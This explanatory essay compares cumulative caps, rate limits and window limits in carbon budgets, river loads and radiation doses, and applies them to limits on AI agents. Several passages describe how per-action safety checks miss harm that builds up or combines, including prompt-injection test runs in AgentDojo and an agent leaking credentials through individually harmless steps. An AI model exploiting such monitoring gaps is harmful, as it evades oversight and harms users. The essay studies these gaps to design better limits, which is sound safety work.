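# Cumulative caps and rate limits in environmental regulation as models for limits on AI systems

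## Limits on the pace of harm and limits on its total

Environmental regulators can limit how much of a pollutant enters the air, a river or a human body in each hour, day or year, or how much enters in total for as long as the rule lasts. A permit for a set number of kilograms a day limits the pace, while a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit before warming passes a chosen temperature, limits the total. The difference matters much more for lasting harm than for harm that disappears overnight, because small daily amounts, each within the rule, can add up to damage that no regulator would have permitted all at once.

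AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking one action after another, raise a similar problem. Many safety checks on agents examine each action separately. *SafetyDrift* (2026) calls a sequence of actions "safety drift" when each action looks safe in its immediate context but together they violate a safety property. Environmental law is a reasonable place to look for models because regulators have spent decades setting limits, tracking use against them and deciding what to do with unused amounts.

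### A town's water pumps

In a simplified, invented example, an AI system runs the pumps that supply a town with water. Every morning it proposes one pumping schedule for the day. A separate program, the *gate*, estimates how much wear the schedule will cause in the pipes and allows it only if the estimate is 1 unit or less. The town's engineers need the pipes to last ten years, and the pipes can bear 1,000 units of wear in that time.

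One unit of wear a day is a thousandth of what the pipes can take, but over ten years the gate permits 3,650 units (leaving out leap days). If the AI system uses the full unit every day, the pipes reach their limit after 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months. The gate then approves the schedule for day 1,001 just as it approved the one for day 1. An inspector would find no fault in the gate, because it measures wear correctly and has never approved a day above the daily limit.

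### The limits and their formulas

Call the amount of harm added in one period the *flow*, and write it e(t), where t numbers the periods. For the pipes, e(t) is the wear on day t. The amount present at a given moment is the *stock*, S(t). How the stock grows depends on its *persistence*, which the symbol γ (gamma) expresses as the share of the stock that disappears in each period:

S(t) = (1 − γ) × S(t − 1) + e(t)

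At γ = 0 nothing ever disappears, and the stock is the sum of all past flows plus whatever was there at the start.

A *rate limit* puts a ceiling r on the flow in each period:

e(t) ≤ r, for every t

The gate applies a rate limit of r = 1 unit a day. A *cumulative cap* puts a ceiling B on the sum of all flows over the whole life of the rule, from period 1 to the last period T:

e(1) + e(2) + … + e(T) ≤ B

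For the pipes, B is 1,000 units and T is 3,650 days. A cap doesn't restrict timing, so the AI system could satisfy this one with about 0.27 units a day for ten years, or with 1,000 units on the first day and none afterwards.

Between the two lies the *window limit*, a ceiling W on the sum of flows within a stated span of w periods:

e(t + 1) + e(t + 2) + … + e(t + w) ≤ W, for every window

A limit of 100 units of wear per 365-day year would be a window limit. It would allow 30 units on a difficult day but still limit the total over ten years to 1,000. A window one period long is the same as a rate limit, and a window as long as the life of the rule is the same as a cumulative cap.

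At a constant rate r above zero, the total after T periods is r × T, which exceeds any finite cap B once T is greater than B / r. Lowering r delays this but does not prevent it. The pipes last 1,000 days at 1 unit a day, about 3,700 days at 0.27 units (some seven weeks more than the ten years), and 274 years at 0.01 units.

So a regulator who knows how long a rule will run can turn a cap into a rate limit by division, and a limit of 1,000 / 3,650 ≈ 0.27 units a day would work for the town. This method fails if the period is unknown or grows. If the town keeps the pipes for fifteen years, a gate set at 0.27 permits 1,478 units rather than 1,000.

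A rate limit that falls over time can keep the total within a cap forever. If the gate's daily ceiling started at 1 unit and shrank by 0.1 per cent every day, the total permitted wear would approach but never exceed 1,000 units, because 1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.999) = 1,000.

### Two meanings of "rate"

Environmental law also uses "rate" for a ceiling on harm per unit of output, such as grams per kilometre driven. To keep the meanings apart, call this an *intensity limit* and reserve "rate limit" for ceilings per unit of time. If q(t) is the output in period t, an intensity limit i requires

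e(t) / q(t) ≤ i, for every t

so the permitted flow is i × q(t) and grows with output.

This distinction arose in the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) June 2014 proposal for existing power plants. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the proposal gave each state a goal in pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity and let states convert that goal into a target in metric tons. *A Mass-Based Cap for Power Plants*, from the advocacy group the Center for Progressive Reform, objected that emissions under a per-megawatt-hour limit rise whenever demand for electricity rises, whereas a limit in tons holds however much electricity the plants generate. The group's model was the US acid rain programme, which limits sulphur dioxide in tons per year. An annual limit in tons does not depend on output, but it resets every January.

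A check on each action of an AI system is also an intensity limit, with the action as the unit of output. The pump gate works as a daily limit only because the AI system submits one schedule a day. If the system submitted one every hour and the gate applied the same 1-unit test to each, the gate would permit 24 units of wear a day, and the pipes could wear out in six weeks.

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) shows that limiting harm per action can leave the share of runs with harm unchanged. The study used 984 recorded runs from each of two language models acting as agents in AgentDojo, a test environment in which the text that tools return may contain planted instructions meant to divert the agent from its user's task. The researchers replayed the runs under a rule that stops the agent when an action looks too risky. They tuned the rule to limit the harmful-step rate, which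 is 1 divided by the number of actions taken if harm occurred in the run, and 0 if it did not. The rule kept that rate within its budget, but the share of runs in which harm occurred exceeded the same budget. At three of the four settings shown, that share was 13.3, 13.3 and 22.5 per cent, the same as without the rule.

The result follows from dividing harmful steps by total steps. One leak in a run of twenty actions gives a harmful-step rate of 5 per cent, and twenty more harmless actions lower it to 2.5 per cent without undoing the leak. The experiment does not cleanly compare the two measures, because this stopping rule also used only the proposed action and none of the history. Nobody has independently audited the team's record of which runs were harmful. The dilution of the rate by harmless actions does not depend on the experiment, and Yu and colleagues also prove it as a proposition.

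### Carbon budgets, river loads and radiation doses

Carbon budgets come closest to a pure cumulative cap. Warming from carbon dioxide rises nearly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, so climate scientists can estimate the total, in gigatonnes (billions of tonnes), that is compatible with a given temperature. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) updates the estimates of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. It puts the remaining budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C at 130 gigatonnes from the start of 2026. At the current rate of about 42 gigatonnes a year, emissions would use that up in a little more than three years. This estimate binds a government only if that government adopts it.

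A *total maximum daily load* (TMDL) is the largest amount of one pollutant that may enter a river, lake or other body of water while the water still meets its quality standard. According to EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*, US states calculate these loads for the waters they list as impaired, and EPA must either approve a state's figure or replace it. The load is the sum of the shares for point sources such as treatment works, the shares for diffuse sources and natural background, and a *margin of safety* left unallocated to cover uncertainty. The unit is usually mass per unit of time, but the federal definition, as reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, also allows toxicity or another "appropriate measure".

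Radiation dose limits apply to individual people. They are usually given in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that adjusts the energy radiation deposits in the body for the harm it does there. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends limits, which national regulators write into law. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* gives 20 mSv a year for workers, averaged over defined five-year periods, with no single year above 50 mSv, and 1 mSv a year for members of the public. US law limits workers to 5 rem (50 mSv) a year, according to eCFR's *Occupational dose limits for adults*.

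River loads and dose limits are therefore not pure caps on a total. A river load is called a daily load, and the word "daily" has legal weight. After a federal appeals court's 2006 decision in *Friends of the Earth v. EPA*, EPA issued *Establishing TMDL "Daily" Loads*, a memorandum on the time increment in which to express these loads. A river that receives exactly its daily load every day for fifty years complies throughout. Most dose limits start again each year. A US worker who received 50 mSv every year for forty years would accumulate 2,000 mSv without breaching the annual limit. The US section mentions a lifetime only for "planned special exposures", exceptional doses that have their own limits. The ICRP recommends a window limit of 100 mSv in five years and a rate limit of 50 mSv a year, which together would allow 800 mSv over forty years.

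### What it means to verify an AI system, and for how long

Verifying an AI system means showing, by proof or by a bound on a probability, that its behaviour meets a written specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides this work among three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces the proof or the bound. The reliability of the result depends on the accuracy of the world model. For the pumps, the world model would predict wear from a schedule, the specification could be that total wear stays at or below 1,000 units, and the verifier would use the model to check whether the schedule meets that specification.

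*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives cautious upper bounds on the probability of harm, which a verifier can compare with an acceptable level. If the verifier applies that level to each action separately, the total risk can still grow with the number of actions. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per action, 10,000 independent actions carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one harm.

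Every proof or test covers a certain length of time, its *verification horizon*, and long horizons are hard to cover. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. A proof that covers n steps then supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the specification will hold in the real world. With daily steps and ε at 1 in 10,000, that lower bound is 99.7 per cent for thirty days and 69 per cent for ten years. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider testing weak over long periods, because the inputs a system receives in use drift away from those its developers tested it on.

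Some papers therefore support short horizons. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests adjusting the horizon to make guarantees more reliable. *A list of core AI safety problems* goes further and proposes a shutdown timer, so that an AI system would have only a short period in which to benefit from any power it gathered.

A short horizon can fail to protect the pipes. Suppose that the verifier checks every morning whether repeating the present schedule for thirty days would keep total wear at or below 1,000 units. After 900 days the schedule correctly passes, because wear a month later will be 930. The same schedule takes the pipes past their limit on day 1,001, which is outside the thirty days checked.

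Whether a later proof catches the problem depends on the world model. If the model treats the pipes as new each morning, it predicts 30 units after thirty days, and the check always passes. If it carries the true stock forward, the check first fails when the stock reaches 971 units. That is early enough to save the pipes, but it leaves 29 units for the remaining 2,679 days.

### Wear, shortfall and bursts

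Pumping too hard also draws down the town's reservoir, but the reservoir refills. If a tenth of any shortfall disappears each day (γ = 0.1), a shortfall of 50 units falls to 45 after one day and to about 2 after thirty, provided the AI system adds nothing to it. A ten-year cap on the sum of shortfalls would make little sense, since a dry week in year one would still count toward the cap in year nine, long after the water had come back. A cap does suit pipe wear, which does not reverse on its own (γ = 0).

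A single surge of pressure can split a water main within seconds, without any accumulated wear, and cause all the harm at once. The useful limit is a ceiling on the pressure that any single action may cause. Having 900 units of allowed wear left would not protect the town, and a cumulative cap without such a ceiling could even permit the surge.

Some harms from AI systems fit none of these patterns because they do not add up as the formula for a cap requires. In *SafetyDrift*'s example, an agent reads an internal document containing credentials and then sends an email. Each action scores zero for harm when checked alone, so the sum is also zero, yet together they can leak the credentials. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) raise a related difficulty in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They suggest that many acceptable replies from an AI assistant might gradually narrow a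 user's views or weaken independent judgment, though they offer this as a mechanism to investigate, not an established effect.

Li and colleagues stress that this kind of accumulation is more than a count of small failures, because the same actions in a different order can have different consequences and a later reply can correct an earlier mistake. They also warn against calling a system safe for sustained use just because a sample of its outputs contained nothing unacceptable. A cumulative cap on such harms would first need a common unit for adding up harm from different days.

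## When harm accumulates: carbon, radiation and river pollution compared

The town's pipes need a cumulative cap and its reservoir does not. Whether another harm is more like the pipes or the reservoir depends on its persistence, γ in the stock equation:

S(t) = (1 − γ) × S(t − 1) + e(t)

If a regulator cares only about the stock and requires it never to exceed a level L, the resulting limit on the flow depends on γ.

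When γ = 0, keeping the stock at or below L means keeping the sum of all flows at or below L − S(0), where S(0) is the starting stock. This is a cumulative cap. The pipes start unworn, so their cap is the full 1,000 units.

At γ = 1, the whole stock disappears before the next flow arrives, so S(t) = e(t) and the limit on the stock is a rate limit of L per period. Noise comes close to this because the sound ends when the machine stops, though any hearing damage may remain.

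Between these extremes, a stock standing at L loses γ × L in each period. A flow of exactly that size replaces the loss and holds the stock at L, while any larger constant flow takes it past L sooner or later. So the highest flow that can go on for ever is

e = γ × L

### The reservoir in numbers

In a dry season the reservoir refills more slowly than the tenth a day assumed earlier. If 5 per cent of the shortfall refills each day and the engineers allow a shortfall of at most 100 megalitres (100 million litres), the highest sustainable flow is 0.05 × 100 = 5 megalitres a day.

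If the AI system starts with a full reservoir and adds 5 megalitres of shortfall every day, the shortfall after t days is 100 × (1 − 0.95ᵗ) megalitres. It reaches 51 megalitres after two weeks, 79 after thirty days and 95 after sixty, and it keeps approaching 100 without exceeding it. Over ten years the system would add 18,250 megalitres, more than 180 times the permitted stock, without the town running out of water.

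At 6 megalitres a day, the shortfall rises toward 6 / 0.05 = 120 megalitres and passes the limit of 100 on day 35. A thirty-day trial of that schedule would end at 94 megalitres and miss the violation, as the thirty-day check on the pipes did.

The choice of limit depends on how long the rule runs as well as on γ. A unit of shortfall lasts 1 / γ = 20 days on average. That is short compared with a ten-year rule, so a limit on the daily flow is enough. Under a three-day emergency rule, almost none of the shortfall refills before the rule ends, so the engineers can treat it as permanent and cap the total.

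### Carbon dioxide and methane

About half of the carbon dioxide that people emitted between 2019 and 2025 stayed in the air. Forster and colleagues report that the concentration rose by 15.6 parts per million over that period. One part per million is about 7.8 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, so the air gained roughly 120 gigatonnes while people emitted about 250. Oceans, soils and plants absorbed the rest.

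The warming from carbon dioxide persists. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that every 1,000 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45 °C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C, and that warming rises almost linearly with total emissions. The relationship is nearly linear because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne traps a little less heat than the one before, because the gas already absorbs most of the radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs most strongly. But oceans and forests also take up a smaller share of each extra tonne, so more of it stays in the air.

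In climate models, two effects also roughly cancel after emissions stop. The ocean keeps absorbing carbon, so the concentration slowly falls, which tends to cool the surface. The ocean also takes up less and less heat as it catches up with past warming, which tends to warm the surface. As a result, the temperature stays roughly level, within a few tenths of a degree, for decades at least. A regulator can therefore treat warming from carbon dioxide as a stock with γ near zero.

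At 42 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the slope implies about 0.19 °C of warming per decade from that gas. Forster and colleagues estimate that total human-caused warming was 0.27 °C per decade from 2016 to 2025. Other greenhouse gases and reduced cooling from aerosols (fine particles that reflect sunlight) can account for the difference.

When γ = 0, the highest sustainable flow is 0 × L, which is zero for any L, so a carbon budget of any size requires net emissions (emissions minus removals) to reach zero. A larger budget only allows more time to get there. A world that cut its emissions by almost nine tenths, to 5 gigatonnes a year, and then stopped cutting would still add 0.45 °C every 200 years. If emissions fell in a straight line from 42 gigatonnes a year, they would have to reach zero in about six years to stay within the 130 gigatonnes left for an even chance of limiting warming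 to 1.5 °C (how scientists calculate that figure is explained later).

Methane behaves more like the reservoir. Chemical reactions in the air remove it, and a pulse shrinks to a little over a third of its size in about twelve years and to one or two per cent in fifty. With yearly steps, γ is about 0.08. Steady emissions lead to a steady concentration, and the warming they cause nearly levels off after a few decades, then rises slowly as the oceans adjust. Cutting the flow lowers the stock and, within decades, the temperature. A limit on annual emissions therefore suits methane, and it need not be zero, although any permanent flow sustains a permanent amount of warming.

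Nitrous oxide, which comes largely from fertilised soils, lasts about a century. Under a twenty-year rule it accumulates almost as carbon dioxide does, because more than four fifths of the first year's emissions remain in the air at the end. Under a 500-year rule it behaves more like methane.

Emission totals often hide these differences. Forster and colleagues put global greenhouse gas emissions for 2024 at 56.8 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, including 9.3 gigatonnes from methane. This unit weights each gas by the heat it traps over a hundred years. Under a cumulative cap in that unit, a cattle herd of constant size would use up allowance every year just as a coal plant does, even though the herd's contribution to warming levels off and the coal plant's keeps growing.

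The equation also takes the flow as given, although some methane sources respond to warming. Methane stood at 1,936 parts per billion in 2025, 70 more than in 2019, so sources still exceed removals. Forster and colleagues cite an estimate that wetlands released 6 to 7 million tonnes more methane a year in 2010–2019 than in the decade before, mostly because of rising temperatures from climate change. A limit on human emissions does not cover that increase.

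### Radiation and the question of repair

High doses of radiation kill enough cells to injure tissue, and most such injuries have a *threshold*, a dose below which they do not happen. *Application of the 2007 Recommendations of the ICRP to the UK* (Cooper, Bouffler and colleagues, 2009) gives 100 milligrays as the level below which no tissue injury is expected. The gray measures the energy that radiation deposits in the body, and for gamma rays one gray counts as one sievert. A dose limit set safely below the threshold prevents the injury.

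Cancer is different, because radiation changes the chance of getting it and not its severity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear facilities in the United States, based its 1991 rules on the *linear no-threshold* (LNT) model, which assumes that this chance rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. In the stock equation, LNT treats cancer risk as a stock with γ = 0, to which each millisievert adds the same amount regardless of earlier doses.

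Cooper and colleagues reproduce the ICRP's risk figure for adults, 4.2 per cent per sievert, which combines cancer and hereditary disease, weighted by severity. On that basis, the 2,000 mSv that US law would allow a worker over forty years carries a risk of about 8 per cent, and the 800 mSv possible under the ICRP's limits about 3 per cent. The ICRP intends such figures as population averages, not as predictions for one person. As Cool explains in *On what basis are the occupational dose limits set to be higher*, the ICRP set its annual limit of 20 mSv by dividing a lifetime total of 1 sievert, so the annual limit is based on a lifetime cap.

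Much of the evidence for LNT comes from the Life Span Study, which has followed Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs for decades. In that group the risk of solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood) rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 milligrays. Below that, any increase is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. If 10,000 people each received 10 mSv, radiation would kill 5 of them, using the ICRP's rounded figure of a 5 per cent risk of death per sievert. Solid cancers would kill about 2,000 of them anyway, based on the NRC's figure of about 20 per cent for Americans, and chance alone moves that number by about 40 in either direction. Even a researcher who knew the ordinary rate exactly would need some 2.5 million people before the extra deaths amounted to two standard deviations.

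Studies of nuclear workers partly avoid this difficulty, because employers recorded each worker's dose from a personal badge throughout their career and some workers accumulated far more than 10 mSv. The largest is the International Nuclear Workers Study, which pooled records from France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Richardson and colleagues published its latest results on solid cancer in the *BMJ* in 2023, comparing death rates at different accumulated doses among 309,932 workers followed for a total of 10.7 million person-years. Of the 103,553 workers who died, 28,089 died of solid cancers. The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52 per cent per gray, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 77 per cent. A career total of 20 milligrays would therefore raise a worker's risk of dying from solid cancer by about 1 per cent, for example from 20 to 20.2 per cent.

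When Richardson and colleagues looked only at workers exposed to less than 100 milligrays, the estimated cancer risk per unit of dose roughly doubled, though with a wider confidence interval. If radiation were harmless below about 100 milligrays, the estimate would have moved toward zero. The lack of smoking records for most workers is a real weakness, but leaving out lung cancer changed the result only modestly.

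These workers received their doses slowly, so the study is also relevant to whether timing matters. The ICRP assumes that a dose received at a low rate does half as much harm per unit as a large, sudden one. Cooper and colleagues note that results from the UK's registry of radiation workers suggest a reduction factor below 2 for cancers other than leukaemia, though they do not rule out a higher one. On either view, spreading a dose over a career removes only some of the harm.

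#### The case against LNT

Critics argue that the body repairs small amounts of damage as it occurs. If repair were complete at low dose rates, γ would be close to 1, the lifetime total would not matter, and a plain rate limit would be the right rule. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power* (2025) summarises a July 2025 report from Idaho National Laboratory that supports this view. The laboratory's researchers conclude that studies have generally shown no statistically significant harm below 100 mSv at low dose rates. They recommend annual limits of 50 mSv for workers, the current US limit, and 5 mSv for the public, five times the current limit. The Health Physics Society, an association of radiation safety specialists, also holds that effects below about 100 mSv above background are not statistically different from zero.

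The lack of significant results is weaker evidence than it seems, because the arithmetic above predicts it for most studies whether or not the harm exists. The argument from repair is better. The NRC accepts that cells repair DNA and adapt to low doses in ways that complicate a straight line. But a threshold would require either that repair never fails at low doses or that a single track of radiation cannot cause damage, and NRC staff judged both unlikely in a 2012 paper. The agency also cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv. That is a fifth of the annual limit for US workers, so even a threshold at that level would not make the limit harmless. Nobody has good measurements below 10 mSv, and using LNT there is a policy choice about whether to risk overestimating or underestimating the harm.

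The classification of a harm can change, as it may for radiation cataracts. Regulators long treated them as an injury with a threshold dose, which the ICRP once put at 1.5 grays and now puts at 0.5, but some research suggests there may be no threshold. The NRC has kept its annual limit for the lens of the eye at 150 mSv, partly because this is less than half the new threshold. That reasoning considers only one year's dose, and if damage to the lens accumulates, a worker exposed at the annual limit would pass 500 mSv in the fourth year.

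#### The US review

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reconsider LNT and the principle based on it, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA requires nuclear operators to keep doses as far below the legal limits as is reasonable. The order also directed the agency to consider "determinate" limits, fixed doses below which operators would need no further precautions.

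The NRC published its answer as a proposed rule on 15 July 2026. It kept the linear model and rejected a fixed safe dose for cancer, because it found too little scientific agreement on any alternative. The proposal would keep the general dose limits but let some workers exceed the annual figure within a five-year total. It would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", with more precautions as doses rise. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) gives examples from current rules: training for workers who expect more than 1 mSv a year, and individual monitoring above 5 mSv.

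Planned guidance would let operators use cost to justify or reject further protection, with $5,200 per person-rem avoided (in 2014 dollars) as an example. A person-rem is 10 mSv received by one person or shared among several. At a 5 per cent risk of death per sievert, that is about $10 million per death avoided. A single price for every unit of dose makes sense only if every unit does the same harm, so the proposed replacement for ALARA still assumes that harm is proportional to dose.

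Supporters of the change object to ALARA's vagueness more than to its science. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), calls ALARA a fair idea but says it forced companies into ever stricter measures because people disagree about what is reasonable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, says the change would remove companies' incentive to keep up practices that protected workers and the public.

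The stock equation gives some support to Lyman's worry. Under LNT, a yearly limit does not cap lifetime risk, and US law sets no lifetime dose limit for ordinary work. ALARA, though vague, reduced workers' total doses. The NRC answers that its limits already protect people adequately and that operators may keep their current programmes. How much doses would rise depends on how many operators keep them.

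As of late November 2026, the rule was still a proposal. Public comments closed on 31 August, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 17 February 2027 as the expected date of the final version, almost three months after the order's deadline of 23 November 2026. McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA.

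### What a river clears and what it keeps

A river dilutes pollutants and carries them away. If it flows at 10 cubic metres a second and the standard for a pollutant is 2 milligrams per litre, it can carry 1,728 kilograms of that pollutant every day without breaching the standard. If the flow drops to 2 cubic metres a second in a dry summer, the river can carry only 346 kilograms a day, and a load that does no harm in spring may kill fish then.

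Rivers also break some pollutants down. Bacteria consume sewage and other organic waste, and if they remove a fifth of what is left each day, about a tenth remains after ten days. The bacteria use up oxygen, while the water takes in more from the air. Oxygen is therefore often lowest a few days' flow downstream of the discharge and recovers after that.

This capacity renews itself only within limits. If a heavy load uses up the oxygen, the bacteria that need it die, and slower processes that produce foul gases take over. In the equation, γ falls when the stock gets too high. If a town exceeds its river's capacity for a few weeks, the river can then be unable to handle even the load that was permitted before.

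Other pollutants build up on the beds of rivers and lakes. Soil washed from fields and building sites fills reservoirs and buries the gravel where fish spawn. Phosphorus from fertiliser and sewage binds to lake mud, which can keep releasing it for ten years or more after the inflow is cut. Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), oily industrial chemicals that hardly break down, are an extreme case. Two General Electric factories released up to about 590 tonnes of them into New York's Hudson River in the three decades before 1977. The company dredged contaminated mud from the river between 2009 and 2015, more than thirty years after the discharges stopped.

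Suppose a lake loses 2 per cent of its phosphorus each year, through washout or permanent burial, and stays clear with up to 100 tonnes. The sustainable load is 2 tonnes a year. If a clean lake starts receiving 10 tonnes a year, there is no visible trouble for eleven years, and the stock passes 100 tonnes in the twelfth. If the stock reaches 150 tonnes, it takes about twenty years to get back to 100 even with no new phosphorus. A total maximum daily load protects such a lake only if the calculation includes the phosphorus already in the mud.

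### Three questions to ask of a harm

Before choosing a limit, a regulator has to know whether the harm adds up. Warming from carbon dioxide adds up nearly exactly, since two tonnes warm the planet about twice as much as one. Cancer risk from radiation also adds up if the linear no-threshold (LNT) model is right. The harm from the agent's credential leak can't be found by adding up its actions, because each one scores zero on its own.

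If the harm does add up, the choice of limit depends on how fast the harm fades compared with how long the rule will run. Pipe wear and warming from carbon dioxide hardly fade, so they need a cap on the total. The reservoir's shortfall and methane fade well within the life of most rules, so a limit on the flow, set at γ × L, is enough.

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 warms the world of 2100 about as much as a tonne emitted in 2040, so a carbon budget can leave the timing of emissions open. For other harms, timing matters even when the total is fixed. Sewage released into a river in a dry month and a pressure surge in a water main do harm because so much arrives at once. Preventing that harm requires a limit on each day or each action, whatever the total.

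Estimating γ too high or too low causes problems. If the town's engineers set the gate at 5 megalitres a day but the reservoir refills by only 1 per cent of the shortfall a day, the shortfall passes 100 megalitres on day 23 and approaches 500. If they instead treat the shortfall as permanent and cap total flow at 100 megalitres, the AI system uses up the cap in twenty days and may never draw the reservoir down again, though the true shortfall is then 64 megalitres and would fall to 14 a month later.

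Engineers can correct either mistake at the reservoir by reading the water level each morning and resetting the gate. Nobody can measure a worker's accumulated cancer risk directly, so regulators can only add up the recorded doses and decide, from evidence like the worker studies, how much of the total still adds to the risk.

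## How the size of a cap is calculated and revised

The cap of 1,000 units in the pipe example was assumed. A regulator has to calculate a cap from measurements and models, and decide how much harm to accept. Scientists calculate the carbon budget from a chosen limit on warming, Ohio calculated a phosphorus load for the Maumee River from the size of algal blooms, and the ICRP derived its radiation limit for workers from a tolerable risk of death.

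### The carbon budget for 1.5 °C

Because warming from carbon dioxide rises almost in proportion to total emissions, dividing the warming still available by the warming per tonne gives the tonnes still available. Forster and colleagues start from the average warming that people had caused over 2016–2025, which was 1.24 °C above the level of 1850–1900. They set aside another 0.10 °C for future warming from everything other than carbon dioxide. That leaves

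1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16 °C

At the central estimate of 0.45 °C per 1,000 gigatonnes, this allows

0.16 / 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 gigatonnes

The 360 gigatonnes are counted from the end of 2020, the middle of the decade, because a ten-year average describes the climate at its midpoint. People had emitted 213 gigatonnes of this by the end of 2025. Forster and colleagues subtract another 7 for feedbacks not included in the other terms, such as carbon escaping from thawing permafrost. That leaves about 140 gigatonnes, but the published figure is 130.

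Rounding explains the gap. Without rounding to 360, the sum gives 136. The temperatures are also rounded, so 1.24 °C could be anything from 1.235 to 1.245 °C, and each hundredth of a degree corresponds to 22 gigatonnes, about half a year of emissions. The published answer was calculated from more precise inputs than those in print, then rounded to the nearest 10.

The 130 gigatonnes go with an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C. For other chances and temperatures, the budgets from the start of 2026, in gigatonnes, are:

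| Chance of staying within the limit | 1.5 °C | 1.7 °C | 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 340 | 930 | 1,800 |
| 33% | 210 | 650 | 1,310 |
| 50% | 130 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 390 | 860 |
| 83% | 30 | 300 | 690 |

These chances reflect uncertainty about one input, the warming per tonne. Its likely range runs up to 0.63 °C per 1,000 gigatonnes, and there is roughly one chance in six that the true value is higher. At 0.63, the available 0.16 °C allows 254 gigatonnes from the end of 2020. Subtracting 220 leaves 34, close to the published 30 for an 83 per cent chance.

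The table leaves out other uncertainties that are just as large. The 0.10 °C for other pollutants is based on methane emissions falling by about half, nitrous oxide by a fifth and sulphur dioxide by four fifths between 2020 and 2050. (Sulphur dioxide forms aerosols that cool the planet, so cutting it adds warming.) The carbon dioxide budget therefore depends partly on how much farmers and gas companies cut methane. Depending on how far the cuts in all three gases succeed, the budget could be around 200 gigatonnes higher or lower, which is more than the whole 130.

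The table also leaves out uncertainty about warming after emissions stop. The main calculation assumes there will be none. In an alternative calculation, Forster and colleagues include that uncertainty and average in a second climate model. The budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C rises to 190 gigatonnes, but the budget for a 67 per cent chance falls to zero and the one for 83 per cent to minus 220. A negative budget means that past emissions are already too high to give that chance, and only removing carbon dioxide from the air could restore it.

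### A phosphorus load for the Maumee River

The Maumee flows into the western end of Lake Erie, where phosphorus feeds blooms of cyanobacteria, microbes that can make water toxic. According to a court complaint published by the campaign group Food & Water Watch (2025), which cites Ohio's own report, the river supplies nearly half of the lake's phosphorus. Ohio EPA's *Maumee Watershed Nutrient Total Maximum Daily Load* (2023) sets out the maximum load, which the federal EPA approved in September 2023.

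The limit on phosphorus from the Maumee River is based on how large an algal bloom is acceptable in Lake Erie. In 2016 the United States and Canada agreed that blooms should be no larger than the mild ones of 2004 and 2012 in nine years out of ten. Researchers used several models to estimate how much phosphorus the river could deliver while meeting that goal. The resulting target was 860 tonnes of phosphorus between March and July, 40 per cent less than in spring 2008, which implies a 2008 load of about 1,430 tonnes.

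The target covers spring because the phosphorus that arrives then largely determines the size of the summer bloom. In the terms used for the pipes, it is a window limit of 153 days that restarts each year. In explaining its approval, EPA (2023) cites the modelling report's conclusion that the reductions need to be in the Maumee's total phosphorus, especially the part carried at high flow.

A regulator also has to choose the weather. US rules call this allowing for *critical conditions*, the combination of flow, load and water quality in which the water is most at risk. For the Maumee the critical condition is a wet spring, since rain washes fertiliser off fields. The target comes with a concentration of 0.23 milligrams of phosphorus per litre, and the two figures match if the river carries an average of 283 cubic metres a second:

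0.23 g/m³ × 283 m³/s × 86,400 s/day × 153 days ≈ 860 tonnes

That is close to the flow of 2008, which only about one spring in ten exceeds. In a spring with half the flow, the same concentration would deliver 430 tonnes. In a spring wetter than that of 2008, the river could exceed 860 tonnes even if every farm had done what the plan asks. For other rivers, such as the one in the earlier example, the worst case is a dry summer.

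Regulators have considerable freedom in choosing a critical period. When EPA (2009) reviewed earlier loads for the Chesapeake Bay region, it found that it had no specific guidance on how to choose one. Its rules only required states to consider critical conditions and seasonal variation.

Once the capacity is known, the state has to divide it up. The Wisconsin Administrative Code sets out the arithmetic as a limit on what sources may receive:

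permitted sources + diffuse sources ≤ capacity − natural background − reserve − margin of safety

The reserve leaves room for future growth, such as a new treatment plant. Ohio's plan for the Maumee also includes a margin and an allowance for growth. The margin's effect on the sum of the sources' shares matters more here than the individual shares.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires a margin that accounts for "any lack of knowledge" about how discharges affect water quality, but it does not specify the margin's size. If a state held back a tenth of the Maumee target (86 tonnes), all sources together would have 774 tonnes, and the cut from 2008 would rise from 40 to 46 per cent. Farmers and treatment works would have to make the extra cut.

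A state can also leave the margin *implicit* by choosing cautious assumptions, for example that less phosphorus settles out on the way than it expects. This meets the rule, but unlike with an explicit margin, nobody can see how large the margin is or release part of it when better data arrive.

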